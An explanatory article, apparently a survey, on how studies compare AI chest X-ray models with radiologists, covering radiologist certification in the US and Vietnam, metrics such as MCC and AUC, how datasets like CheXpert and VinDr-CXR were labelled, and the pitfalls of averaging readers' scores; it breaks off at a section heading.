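# Comparing AI with board-certified radiologists on X-ray datasets from different countries

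## What is being compared when a model is said to match radiologists?

In studies that compare artificial intelligence (AI) with radiologists, a computer model and a group of doctors read the same medical images, and researchers score both against one set of answers. The model is usually a neural network, a program that has learned to recognise abnormalities from a large number of labelled images. Much of this research uses chest X-rays. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) wrote in *CheXternal* that over two billion chest X-rays are taken worldwide each year and that many clinics, in developed as well as developing countries, lack the radiologists to read them in time. Many of the test cases come from two public collections: CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital in the United States, and VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam.

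The claim that a model "matches radiologists" leaves out who the radiologists were, what question they had to answer, how the researchers scored them and who supplied the correct answers.

### What a radiologist decides from a chest X-ray

A chest X-ray shows the heart, lungs, airway, blood vessels, lymph nodes, and the bones of the chest and spine. Air lets the rays through and looks dark, while bone and fluid block more of them and look pale. According to University of Michigan Health's *Chest X-Ray*, an exam usually consists of two pictures, one from the back and one from the side, and doctors cannot always find the cause of a problem from them.

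A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the examination. A standard report has a "findings" section, which describes what is visible, and an "impression" section, which explains what it probably means. A finding is an abnormality that a reader marks as present or absent. Five findings recur in the chest X-ray literature: pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lung tissue), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) and atelectasis (a part of the lung that has lost its air).

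Radiologists hedge in their reports. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air that has leaked into the space around the lung). A comparison with a model removes most of this nuance by reducing each finding to present or absent. It often removes context as well. In the CheXpert comparison, neither the radiologists nor the model had the patient's history or earlier X-rays, and the paper cites older research in which readers did worse without them. The radiologists whom a model "matches" therefore often have less information than they would in a hospital.

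### What "board-certified" means

In the United States, doctors need a medical licence to practise, and board certification is a further qualification in a specialty. The American Board of Radiology (ABR) certifies radiologists. According to ABR's *Get Certified in Diagnostic Radiology (DR)*, candidates must complete a year of clinical training and a four-year residency, hold a licence, and pass two exams. They take the Qualifying (Core) Exam, a three-day computer-based test, after 36 months of residency. In 2026, 93% of the 1,598 residents taking it for the first time passed. They take the Certifying Exam at least a year after residency. After 2027, an oral exam of seven 25-minute sessions will replace the current Certifying Exam. The American Osteopathic Board of Radiology's *Osteopathic Board Certification* describes a separate osteopathic route with its own written and oral exams.

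A board-certified radiologist is not necessarily a chest specialist, because the certificate covers diagnostic radiology as a whole. Everyone who takes the Core Exam answers questions on chest imaging, but in the Certifying Exam candidates choose three modules from twelve areas, and chest imaging is only one of them.

Vietnam has no direct counterpart to board certification. Doctors hold a practising licence and, separately, a specialist qualification. The Ministry of Health or a provincial health department issues the licence. ASEAN's *Full Licensing Registration* (2025), a guide for foreign applicants, lists a 12-month hospital internship among the conditions for licensing doctors. The health minister acknowledged in Việt Nam News' *Members appointed to National Medical Council as medical practice certification exams set* that the country has had no national licensing examination. According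 to Báo Chính phủ's *Sẽ có 2 kỳ kiểm tra năng lực hành nghề* (2026), the first examinations are due in March and December 2027 for four broad categories of doctor, with no separate examination for radiologists.

The specialist qualification has several levels. Kiet (2009), in *State and future of radiology and nuclear medicine in Vietnam*, described a nine-month basic course, a two-year Level I qualification, and a further two years for Level II, which requires at least five years' experience as a Level I specialist. The basic course is the most common. Of 1,708 radiology trainees at nine universities in 2022–2023, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *The Growing Problem of Radiologist Shortage*, counted 1,042 in basic radiology, 443 at Level I, 61 at Level II and 98 in residencies, with the rest taking master's degrees. *Vietnam plans to overhaul specialist doctor training from 2027* (Tuoi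 Tre News, 2026) describes a draft health ministry plan that would replace the two specialist levels from 2027 with a longer pathway, taking about ten years from the start of medical school.

The nearest Vietnamese equivalent of a board-certified radiologist is a licensed doctor with a Level I or II qualification, or a completed residency, in diagnostic imaging. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 17 radiologists who labelled the dataset were certified in diagnostic radiology, held certificates from the Ministry of Health and had at least eight years' experience. That description fits more than one of these training routes. American board certification would guarantee that every reader had passed a common examination, but it would not set a minimum of experience.

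### Turning a score into a yes or no

Radiologists in these studies usually end up with a yes or no for each finding, while a model outputs a score, typically between 0 and 1. For one patient with fluid around both lungs, the CheXpert model gave the frontal image a score of 0.936 for pleural effusion. To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every score at or above it as a yes. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

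Suppose that 100 patients have chest X-rays and 20 of them have a pleural effusion. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.) At a threshold of 0.5 the model produces this table:

| | Effusion present (20) | Effusion absent (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive (24) | 16 true positives (TP) | 8 false positives (FP) |
| Model negative (76) | 4 false negatives (FN) | 72 true negatives (TN) |

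The usual measures all come from these four cells.

- Sensitivity, the share of patients with the finding whom the model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 16 / 20 = 0.80.
- Specificity, the share of patients without the finding whom the model clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 72 / 80 = 0.90.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the finding: TP / (TP + FP) = 16 / 24 = 0.67.
- F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 32 / 44 = 0.73.
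- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC): (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] = 1,120 / 1,708 = 0.66.

F1 ignores true negatives, so it would not change if a thousand more healthy patients were correctly cleared. MCC uses all four cells. It ranges from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every answer right). Rajpurkar and colleagues made it their main measure because it is high only when the results are good in all four cells.

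Prevalence, the share of cases in a dataset that have the finding, affects some of these measures and not others. It is 20% in the example. If only 50 of 1,000 patients had an effusion, a prevalence of 5%, and the model's sensitivity stayed at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.90, the model would find 40 effusions and raise 95 false alarms. Positive predictive value would fall from 0.67 to 0.30, F1 from 0.73 to 0.43 and MCC from 0.66 to 0.45, although the model would be just as good at distinguishing patients with an effusion from those without. Prevalence varies more than this between real datasets. Pleural effusion is positive in 40% of CheXpert's training studies and in 3.7% of VinDr-CXR's test images.

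The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing computer-assisted detection devices, warns that readers may change how they read once they sense that a study contains unusually many abnormal cases. Prevalence can therefore affect a radiologist's sensitivity and specificity, even though neither formula includes it.

### Why a model is a curve and a radiologist is a point

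The threshold of 0.5 was a choice. Other thresholds, applied to the same 100 patients, give other results:

| Threshold | Effusions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.975 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 48 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.34 |

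Each row is an operating point, a pair of sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of these points, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity, the false alarm rate, on the horizontal. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nobody, to the top right, where the model flags everybody. A good model's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner, while random guessing produces a diagonal line from bottom left to top right.

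The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number. Joining the points above with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.92. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It does not depend on prevalence. It also requires no threshold, so it does not show how the model will behave at the threshold a hospital sets. MCC can also hide differences between thresholds. It is 0.66 at both 0.7 and 0.5, but the model misses eight effusions at 0.7 and four at 0.5.

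A radiologist who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, so they appear on the plot as a single point. This is partly a result of how researchers collect the answers. Irvin and colleagues had their radiologists grade each finding as present, uncertain likely, uncertain unlikely or absent, and then counted the first two grades as a yes. Moving that cutoff would have given each reader three points on the plot. In the reader study of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists entered a yes or no with a confidence from 1 to 5, which is enough to draw a rough curve. For studies that rely on ROC curves, the FDA recommends finer scales, such as 7 or 100 points, but it wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit clinical decision. The single point describes that kind of decision, which radiologists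 have to make in practice.

Suppose a radiologist reads the same 100 X-rays, catches 14 effusions and raises 10 false alarms. This radiologist's point lies below the model's curve, because at a threshold of 0.5 the model catches 16 effusions with only 8 false alarms. A second radiologist catches 17 with 4 false alarms. This radiologist's point lies above the curve, because the model would need a threshold below 0.5 to catch 17, and it would then raise at least 8 false alarms.

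Irvin and colleagues used this test. They plotted three radiologists against the model's curve for each of five findings, and for pleural effusion all three points fell below it. Such a result shows that the model does better than the reader at some threshold, but not necessarily at the one a hospital would use. With the threshold at 0.9, the model in the example misses 14 effusions and raises no false alarms, while the first radiologist misses 6 and raises 10. Which is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Picking the threshold after seeing the test results also favors the model, since the radiologists had to settle on their answers beforehand. Chance can affect the comparison too. With 20 effusions in the example, a single changed answer moves sensitivity by 0.05. Irvin and colleagues, who had 500 studies, acknowledged that they ran no statistical test on the gap between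 model and radiologists.

### The model, the benchmark radiologists and the reference standard

Calculating any of the scores above requires knowing which patients have an effusion. The reference standard is the answer that researchers treat as correct. The FDA's guidance allows several sources for it, including a biopsy, a laboratory test, a follow-up scan and the judgement of expert clinicians. Chest X-ray studies mostly rely on clinicians. Researchers compare the model with the benchmark radiologists, who read the same cases and are scored in the same way.

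Eight board-certified radiologists separately labelled each of CheXpert's 500 test studies. The majority vote of five became the reference standard, and the other three served as the benchmark. The FDA likewise recommends that clinicians who help set the reference standard should not also be readers in the study. Overlap can give the radiologists an advantage over the model. For example, if a benchmark radiologist sits on a panel of three and the other two members disagree about an image, that radiologist's vote decides the reference label and is then counted as correct.

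Using different radiologists for the reference panel and the benchmark does not remove every link between the model and the panel. Three of the five radiologists on the CheXpert panel had also labelled the 200 validation studies that Irvin and colleagues used to choose the final version of their model, and those three could form a majority of the panel. Any labelling habits they shared would favour the model over the benchmark radiologists, though the effect is probably small because the patients were different.

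A panel that reads only the X-ray can also be wrong as a group, for instance by missing an effusion too small to show. A high score against such a panel means that the model agrees closely with several experts who saw the same image, but not necessarily that it is right about the patient.

### Better on these cases, or better elsewhere?

A study of this kind can test whether the model reads these particular cases better than these particular radiologists. It can also test whether the model would still do so with different patients, X-ray machines and readers, but that requires a second set of cases from somewhere else.

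Rajpurkar and colleagues tested eight models trained on CheXpert, unchanged, on 420 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, another American hospital, and compared them with radiologists. For cardiomegaly, the models' average MCC dropped from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at the NIH. The radiologists' MCC also dropped, from 0.566 to 0.492, and Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that the NIH cases may have been harder. The models' lead still shrank, from 0.077 to 0.025, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. A different group of radiologists read the NIH images, which may explain part of the change.

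## How were CheXpert, VinDr-CXR and the other collections built?

Hospitals store chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports on them. To label a collection, researchers can run software over these reports, which is cheap enough for hundreds of thousands of images, or pay radiologists to look at the images again. Stanford researchers labelled CheXpert's training images from reports and had radiologists label the much smaller test sets. The Vietnamese team that built VinDr-CXR had radiologists label every image.

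Comparisons of AI with radiologists also repeatedly use ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, PadChest from Spain, and MIMIC-CXR from Boston.

| Collection | Hospital | Images | Patients | Views | Main source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, United States | 224,316 | 65,240 | Front and side | Reports (training), radiologists (validation and test) |
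| VinDr-CXR | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital, Vietnam | 18,000 | Not released | Front, adults only | Radiologists |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, United States | 112,120 | 30,805 | Front | Reports |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | 67,205 | Front and side | Reports |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, United States | 377,110 | 63,945 | Front and side | Reports |

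The patient counts for PadChest and MIMIC-CXR come from *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026). That study used only the frontal images, so the full collections may include slightly more patients.

### CheXpert

Irvin and colleagues built CheXpert from examinations of inpatients and outpatients at Stanford between October 2002 and July 2017. One examination, or study, can contain several images. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) lists 223,414 training images from 64,540 patients, 234 validation images from 200 patients and 668 test images from 500 patients. No patient appears in more than one of these sets. In the training set, the 857 patients with more than 20 images each make up 1.3% of the patients and account for 12% of the images.

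Every image has labels for 14 observations. Besides the five introduced earlier, these include pneumothorax, pneumonia, fracture, lung lesion, an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the tissues between the lungs) and lung opacity, a general term for an area of lung that looks whiter than it should. "Pleural other" covers abnormalities of the lung's lining such as thickening, "support devices" covers tubes, pacemakers and similar equipment, and "no finding" is meant for images without abnormalities. After a radiologist read 1,000 reports, the team chose observations that were common in the reports and clinically relevant. It included pneumonia even though doctors also use symptoms and tests to diagnose it.

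For the training images, a rule-based program called the CheXpert labeller turned each report into labels in three steps.

1. Mention extraction. The program searches the "impression" section of the report for phrases on a long list that radiologists compiled, covering the different ways of naming each observation.
2. Mention classification. Rules that use the grammar of the sentence sort each mention into positive, negative or uncertain. The program looks for certain expressions of doubt first, then for negation, then for other expressions of doubt, and treats whatever is left as positive. The order matters. If the negation rules came first, the word "exclude" would turn "cannot exclude pneumothorax" into a negative.
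3. Mention aggregation. One positive mention makes the observation positive for the whole study. Without a positive mention, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If all the mentions are negative, the label is negative, and if there are none, the label stays blank.

In one example report, a radiologist described a diffuse pattern in the lungs that might be an infection or old scarring, saw no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax, and noted old rib fractures. The labeller marked lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain, and consolidation, pleural effusion and pneumothorax as negative. It left edema, atelectasis and cardiomegaly blank.

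The "uncertain" label covers both cases where the radiologist doubted the diagnosis and cases where the wording is ambiguous without the earlier X-rays. For example, "heart size is stable" could describe a normal heart or an enlarged one. Some findings are labelled uncertain more often than positive. The labeller marked consolidation as uncertain in 12.8% of training studies and positive in 6.8%. Anyone who trains a model on CheXpert has to decide how to treat these cases, and Irvin and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the finding. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive gave a validation AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. Stanford's reports often use the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both findings uncertain, but radiologists who looked at the images often decided that such cases were atelectasis and not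 consolidation.

Blank labels are more common than uncertain ones in CheXpert. For pleural effusion, 38.6% of the training images are labelled positive, 15.8% negative, 5.2% uncertain and 40.4% blank. Irvin and colleagues' published prevalence figures count blank labels as negative, which assumes that a radiologist would have mentioned an effusion if there had been one.

Two board-certified radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand to check the labelling program. Pooled over all observations, the program's F1 was 0.969 for finding mentions, 0.952 for recognising negation and 0.848 for recognising uncertainty. These scores measure how well the program extracts what a report states, not whether the report was right about the image.

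The 500 test studies are a random sample from the patients behind those 1,000 reports. The eight radiologists labelled them from the images alone. The reference panel consisted of the three who had also labelled the validation set and two whom the team picked at random from the other five. In the radiologists' labels, an image with atelectasis or consolidation automatically counts as having a lung opacity. The training labels do not follow this rule, and only 5,574 of the 14,783 training images labelled positive for consolidation are also positive for lung opacity.

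Stanford originally kept the test set private and used it to score models that outside teams submitted to a public competition. Stanford ML Group's *What is CheXpert?* says the competition has closed and the test labels are now public on GitHub. Developers of newer models could therefore have trained on the test labels, deliberately or not. The eight radiologists' separate reads are harder to get. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), a catalogue entry from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), says that researchers can request the reads from the CheXpert team but have no right to redistribute them. According to the same entry, the readers' agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices and low for pneumonia and consolidation.

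Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize* adds the locations of ten findings to CheXpert's validation and test images. Two board-certified radiologists outlined the findings on both sets, and a separate group of three outlined them on the test images to serve as a human benchmark. The outlines can be used to compare where a model and a radiologist locate an abnormality, which the original test set did not allow.

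### VinDr-CXR

Nguyen and colleagues started from more than 100,000 X-rays that the two Hanoi hospitals took between 2018 and 2020 on machines from eight manufacturers. A small neural network filtered out X-rays of other body parts or of children, side views and poor-quality images, and people checked the rest by hand. The team then drew 18,000 images at random, 15,000 for training and 3,000 for testing.

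All VinDr-CXR images are posteroanterior (PA) views, in which the rays pass through the patient from back to front. Patients normally stand for this view. Those too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) view, from front to back, often in bed. CheXpert contains both views. Including only PA views in VinDr-CXR probably left out many of the sickest patients in the two hospitals.

A committee of the hospitals' most experienced radiologists proposed VinDr-CXR's 28 labels, choosing conditions that were common and that a reader could tell apart on an X-ray. Twenty-two are "local" labels, for which the radiologist also draws a box around the abnormality. The other six are "global" labels for the whole image: lung tumour, pneumonia, tuberculosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, other diseases and no finding. The list overlaps only partly with CheXpert's, as it has separate labels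 for tuberculosis, interstitial lung disease, pulmonary fibrosis and an enlarged aorta, and none for support devices. Unlike in CheXpert, lung opacity is not an umbrella term that includes consolidation, since the test set has fewer images with lung opacity (84) than with consolidation (96).

The 17 radiologists worked remotely and had no clinical information. For each training image, three of them marked the findings independently. The released files give all three sets of answers, 45,000 reads in total, with a code for each reader. Anyone who accepts the data agreement can download them.

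For the test images, three radiologists again read each image separately. Two more experienced radiologists then reviewed the three sets of annotations, discussed them and decided the final labels. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a consensus of five radiologists, but it differs from CheXpert's majority of five, in which each radiologist voted without seeing the others' answers and a finding needed three votes. In Hanoi, the two senior radiologists saw the earlier answers and could overrule all three readers.

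The public files for VinDr-CXR's 3,000-image test set contain only the final consensus for each image, with no reader codes, so they provide a reference standard but don't show how often a single radiologist was right. Researchers who want to compare a model with radiologists on these images have to recruit new readers.

The training set's three reads could serve as a substitute, but using one reader as the benchmark leaves only two to set the reference standard. Where those two disagree, there is no majority, and no senior radiologist reviewed the images to resolve the disagreement.

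### The NIH subset, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR

ChestX-ray14 has labels for 14 findings, which software extracted from reports. The 420 NIH images in the *CheXternal* comparison come from this collection. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, sampled images at random, then added examples of under-represented findings until each of the 14 had at least 50 cases according to the report labels. Even hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), the rarest finding in the training data, had to be labeled in at least 50 of the 420 images, or about 12%. Because of this selection, prevalence in the subset doesn't show how common these conditions are among NIH patients.

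Three board-certified radiologists specialising in the heart and chest, with an average of 15 years' experience, read the 420 images separately, and their majority vote became the reference standard. The benchmark group was six board-certified radiologists from three academic institutions, with an average of 12 years' experience, and three senior residents. They saw the images at 1,024 pixels, about half the usual resolution or less, and took 240 minutes on average, or 34 seconds per image. Rajpurkar and colleagues withheld these reads so that they could keep using the images to test models.

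Google produced another set of expert labels for NIH images. According to Google Cloud's documentation, three radiologists read each image separately. If they disagreed, the image went back to them with the anonymous labels and notes from the previous round, for up to five rounds. The readers for the test images came from a pool of 11 ABR-certified radiologists. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-based annotations for ChestX-ray14 used a different list of labels from the report-based ones and are no longer public, which may mean that researchers can no longer download Google's labels.

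PadChest has a much longer list of labels, with 174 findings and 19 diagnoses. According to *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (2025), radiologists labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a text classifier trained on their work labelled the other 73%. Papers sometimes wrongly describe that 27% as hand-labelled images. A smaller subset, PadChest-GR, has image-level labels from several radiologists. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, a competition on rare findings, used this subset for its development and test sets. The organisers also built a second test set from NIH images, selecting those that might show rare findings and having each one reviewed independently.

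MIMIC-CXR covers 227,827 studies from 2011 to 2016, according to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019). Its labels come from two text-processing programs, including the CheXpert labeller. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR therefore share a list of 14 observations and rules for reading reports, which makes them easier to combine with each other than with PadChest or VinDr-CXR. The shared program does not remove differences in how Boston and Stanford radiologists write reports.

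### How common each finding is

The table below gives the percentage of cases with each finding. The CheXpert training figures are percentages of studies and come from the report labeller. The CheXpert validation figures are percentages of images, labelled by the majority of three radiologists. The VinDr-CXR training figures use the majority of the three separate reads, and the test figures use the consensus.

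| Finding | CheXpert training, positive (187,641 studies) | CheXpert training, uncertain | CheXpert validation (234 images) | VinDr-CXR training (15,000 images) | VinDr-CXR test (3,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 40.3 | 5.0 | 28.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Edema | 26.1 | 6.2 | 19.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.3 | 3.5 | 29.1 | 12.1 | 10.3 |
| Atelectasis | 15.6 | 15.7 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
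| Consolidation | 6.8 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 9.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pneumonia | 2.4 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Lung opacity | 49.4 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Tuberculosis | No label | No label | No label | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Support devices | 56.4 | 0.5 | 45.7 | No label | No label |
| No finding | 8.9 | 0 | 16.2 | 70.7 | 68.4 |

Much of the difference between the two countries' columns comes from the patients. More than half of the CheXpert training studies show a tube, a pacemaker or another device, which suggests many of the patients were seriously ill in hospital. About 70% of the VinDr-CXR images have no finding. Edema appears in about a quarter of CheXpert's training studies but in only one of VinDr-CXR's 15,000 training images. None of VinDr-CXR's test images show edema, so researchers cannot use them to measure a model's sensitivity for it.

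The labelling method also affects how common a finding appears, even within one hospital. Cardiomegaly is positive in 12.3% of CheXpert's training studies and 29.1% of its validation images, and atelectasis and consolidation are also about twice as common in the validation set. The validation patients are a random sample from the same collection, and although 200 patients give only rough percentages, gaps this wide are unlikely to be chance. A more likely reason is that the validation radiologists had to answer for every observation on the list, whereas a radiologist writing a report for a colleague can leave out a slightly enlarged heart that is already known. Rajpurkar and colleagues made a similar point about their NIH readers, who marked every finding whether or not it mattered clinically.

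Pleural effusion, by contrast, falls from 40.3% in training to 28.6% in validation. Repeat examinations probably explain part of this. Patients with an effusion may have many X-rays during one stay, and the training set counts all of them, while the validation set has one study per patient.

VinDr-CXR's training and test sets also differ, although both are random samples from the same pool. Atelectasis is seven times as common in the test set as in the training set, and interstitial lung disease rises from 1.0% to 7.4%. In the training set, a finding that only one of three readers marked is rejected by majority vote, whereas in the test set the senior radiologists could review that reader's mark and accept it. The patients may also differ somewhat. Where the files record age, the median is 44 in the training set and 32 in the test set, which would fit the fall in enlarged aortas from 15.7%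 to 7.3%. These figures alone are not enough to separate the effects of labelling procedure and patient differences.

### New reads and new collections in 2025 and 2026

Several teams have recently had radiologists reread the public images, mostly from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. None of the projects described here added separate reads to VinDr-CXR's test set.

For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists each checked the existing labels of 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, with 20 images per collection for each of six classes. On CheXpert, both radiologists agreed with fewer than 40% of the labels for pneumonia, pneumothorax and lung cancer. The lung cancer figure is hard to interpret because CheXpert has a label for "lung lesion" but not for lung cancer. The radiologists disagreed with each other on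 about a fifth of the images in each collection. The paper attributes this to image quality, but experienced radiologists often disagree about good images too.

The largest rereading is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), with 103,592 reads of 50,312 images from CheXpert Plus, a later release of CheXpert that includes the reports. The 501 readers worked in 71 countries, among them the United States and Vietnam. Of these, 222 were attending or staff radiologists, who contributed about a third of the reads, and the others were residents and fellows. Each reader described the image aloud while tracing the regions they were looking at, and the researchers matched the findings the readers named to CheXpert's 14 labels.

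Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when readers agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, 0.90 for pleural effusion and 0.89 for cardiomegaly, but 0.71 for edema, 0.61 for consolidation and 0.30 for pneumonia. Readers named an effusion in 82.5% of the cases where the original report had one, but the figure for consolidation was only 41.9%. Because the readers spoke freely instead of answering yes or no for each finding, an unmentioned finding counts as absent, as it does with labels taken from reports.

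*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes a much smaller project, in which radiologists graded 332 CheXpert X-rays on a five-point scale from "definitely absent" to "definitely present". They had the clinical notes and the other views on screen, to approximate the information they would have in practice. Four radiologists enrolled, but the analysis included only the two who completed more than five reads.

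Fytas and colleagues collected expert labels for both the image and the report of the same patient, which the older datasets lack. They took 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals in England, dated 2019 to 2021. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists labelled the reports without seeing the images. Two radiologists also read 735 MIMIC-CXR images without the reports, but a formula combined their answers instead of a senior colleague settling disagreements. With these paired labels, researchers can score a model against both the image labels and the report labels for the same patients.

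Radiologists can also check labels that a language model has already extracted. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialists in heart and chest imaging from ten institutions in four countries looked at X-rays beside the suggested labels. Three specialists reviewed each study and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree". This is faster than reading from scratch, but their answers cannot serve as independent benchmark reads, because they saw the suggested labels before answering and were told to choose "agree mostly" when a label was merely plausible.

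Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used two of the newer collections, which widen the range of patients. ReXGradient-160K comes from 79 sites in three American health systems. TAIX-Ray, from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, has nearly the opposite case mix to VinDr-CXR. The 50,000 images the team used are all bedside X-rays, from only 11,475 patients, and the labels record how severe each finding is and which side of the chest it is on.

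## How are several radiologists' reads averaged into one benchmark?

CheXpert's test set has three benchmark radiologists and the NIH subset has nine. The radiologists in each group often disagree about the same image. To compare a model with radiologists in general, researchers have to combine the individual reads into one benchmark.

Radiologists disagree for two reasons. Some are better than others at telling patients with a finding from patients without it. Equally skilled radiologists can also have different thresholds, so one marks an effusion on slight evidence while another waits for clear signs. Much of the dispute over averaging is about how to handle these different thresholds.

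### Mean sensitivity and mean specificity

The simplest method is to average the readers' sensitivities and, separately, their specificities. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) argue in *Docs are ROCs* that this systematically underestimates human experts' performance. In a blog post of the same title, Oakden-Rayner cites a review in which over 70% of medical AI studies comparing models with humans reported such averages.

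Suppose that each X-ray gives a reader some amount of evidence for a finding, and that these amounts form one bell curve for patients with the finding and another, of the same width, for patients without it. Statisticians call the resulting ROC curve binormal. If the peaks are 1.9 standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.91.

Two radiologists have exactly this skill. The lenient one has a sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.60, and the strict one has a sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.95. A model has an AUC of 0.88, so it is slightly less skilled than either radiologist. The F1 and MCC columns are calculated for a hypothetical 100 patients, 20 of whom have the finding.

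| | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient radiologist | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Strict radiologist | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the two | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Radiologist of the same skill with a middle threshold | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Model with a middle threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Model with a higher threshold | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

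The model's curve lies below both radiologists' points. At the lenient radiologist's specificity, the model catches 92% of the patients with the finding and the radiologist catches 95%. At the strict radiologist's specificity, the model catches 51% and the radiologist catches 60%. Yet at a middle threshold, the model has higher sensitivity and specificity than the average of the two radiologists. A researcher who plotted only the average would conclude that the model was better than radiologists.

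This happens because ROC curves bulge towards the top left corner, so a straight line between two points on a curve runs underneath it. As *Human Versus Machine* (2021) explains, the mean of several points always falls inside the smallest convex shape that contains them. The further apart the readers' thresholds are, the further the mean falls below the curve. *Empirical Likelihood Based Summary ROC Curve for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Studies* (Tzeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also objects to averaging sensitivity and specificity separately, because doing so ignores that they tend to move in opposite directions as thresholds change.

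The average point still describes how a hospital would perform if it sent each X-ray to one of the two radiologists at random. It would catch 77.5% of the patients with the finding and correctly clear 77.5% of the others. Switching to the model would improve both figures. So would having the two radiologists use the same middle threshold, which would raise both to 83%. The average point therefore estimates how the group performs with its present mix of thresholds, but it is a poor estimate of the group's skill.

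Averaging can also hide how much the radiologists differ. Researchers often add up all the readers' right and wrong answers and calculate a confidence interval from the total, as if one radiologist had read everything. Oakden-Rayner points out that this interval accounts for chance in which cases were selected, but not in which readers were.

### Mean F1 and mean MCC

Another option is to score each radiologist separately, usually by F1 or MCC, and average the scores. The average estimates the expected score of a radiologist picked at random from the group, with each radiologist using their own threshold.

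Thresholds still affect the mean MCC. In the example, the two equally skilled radiologists have MCCs of 0.44 and 0.60, for a mean of 0.52. The less skilled model reaches 0.54 if a researcher picks a suitable threshold. Because only 20 in 100 patients have the finding, MCC tends to be higher for readers who raise few false alarms, so the lenient radiologist lowers the mean.

Researchers often choose the model's threshold to maximise the score they will report. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned by matching MIMIC-CXR images to their reports. For each finding, they picked the threshold with the highest MCC on CheXpert's validation set, then compared the model's test MCC with the radiologists' mean. The radiologists could not tune their answers in this way. They may have accepted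 extra false alarms because a missed finding is worse for the patient, which would lower their mean MCC.

### Averaging over findings

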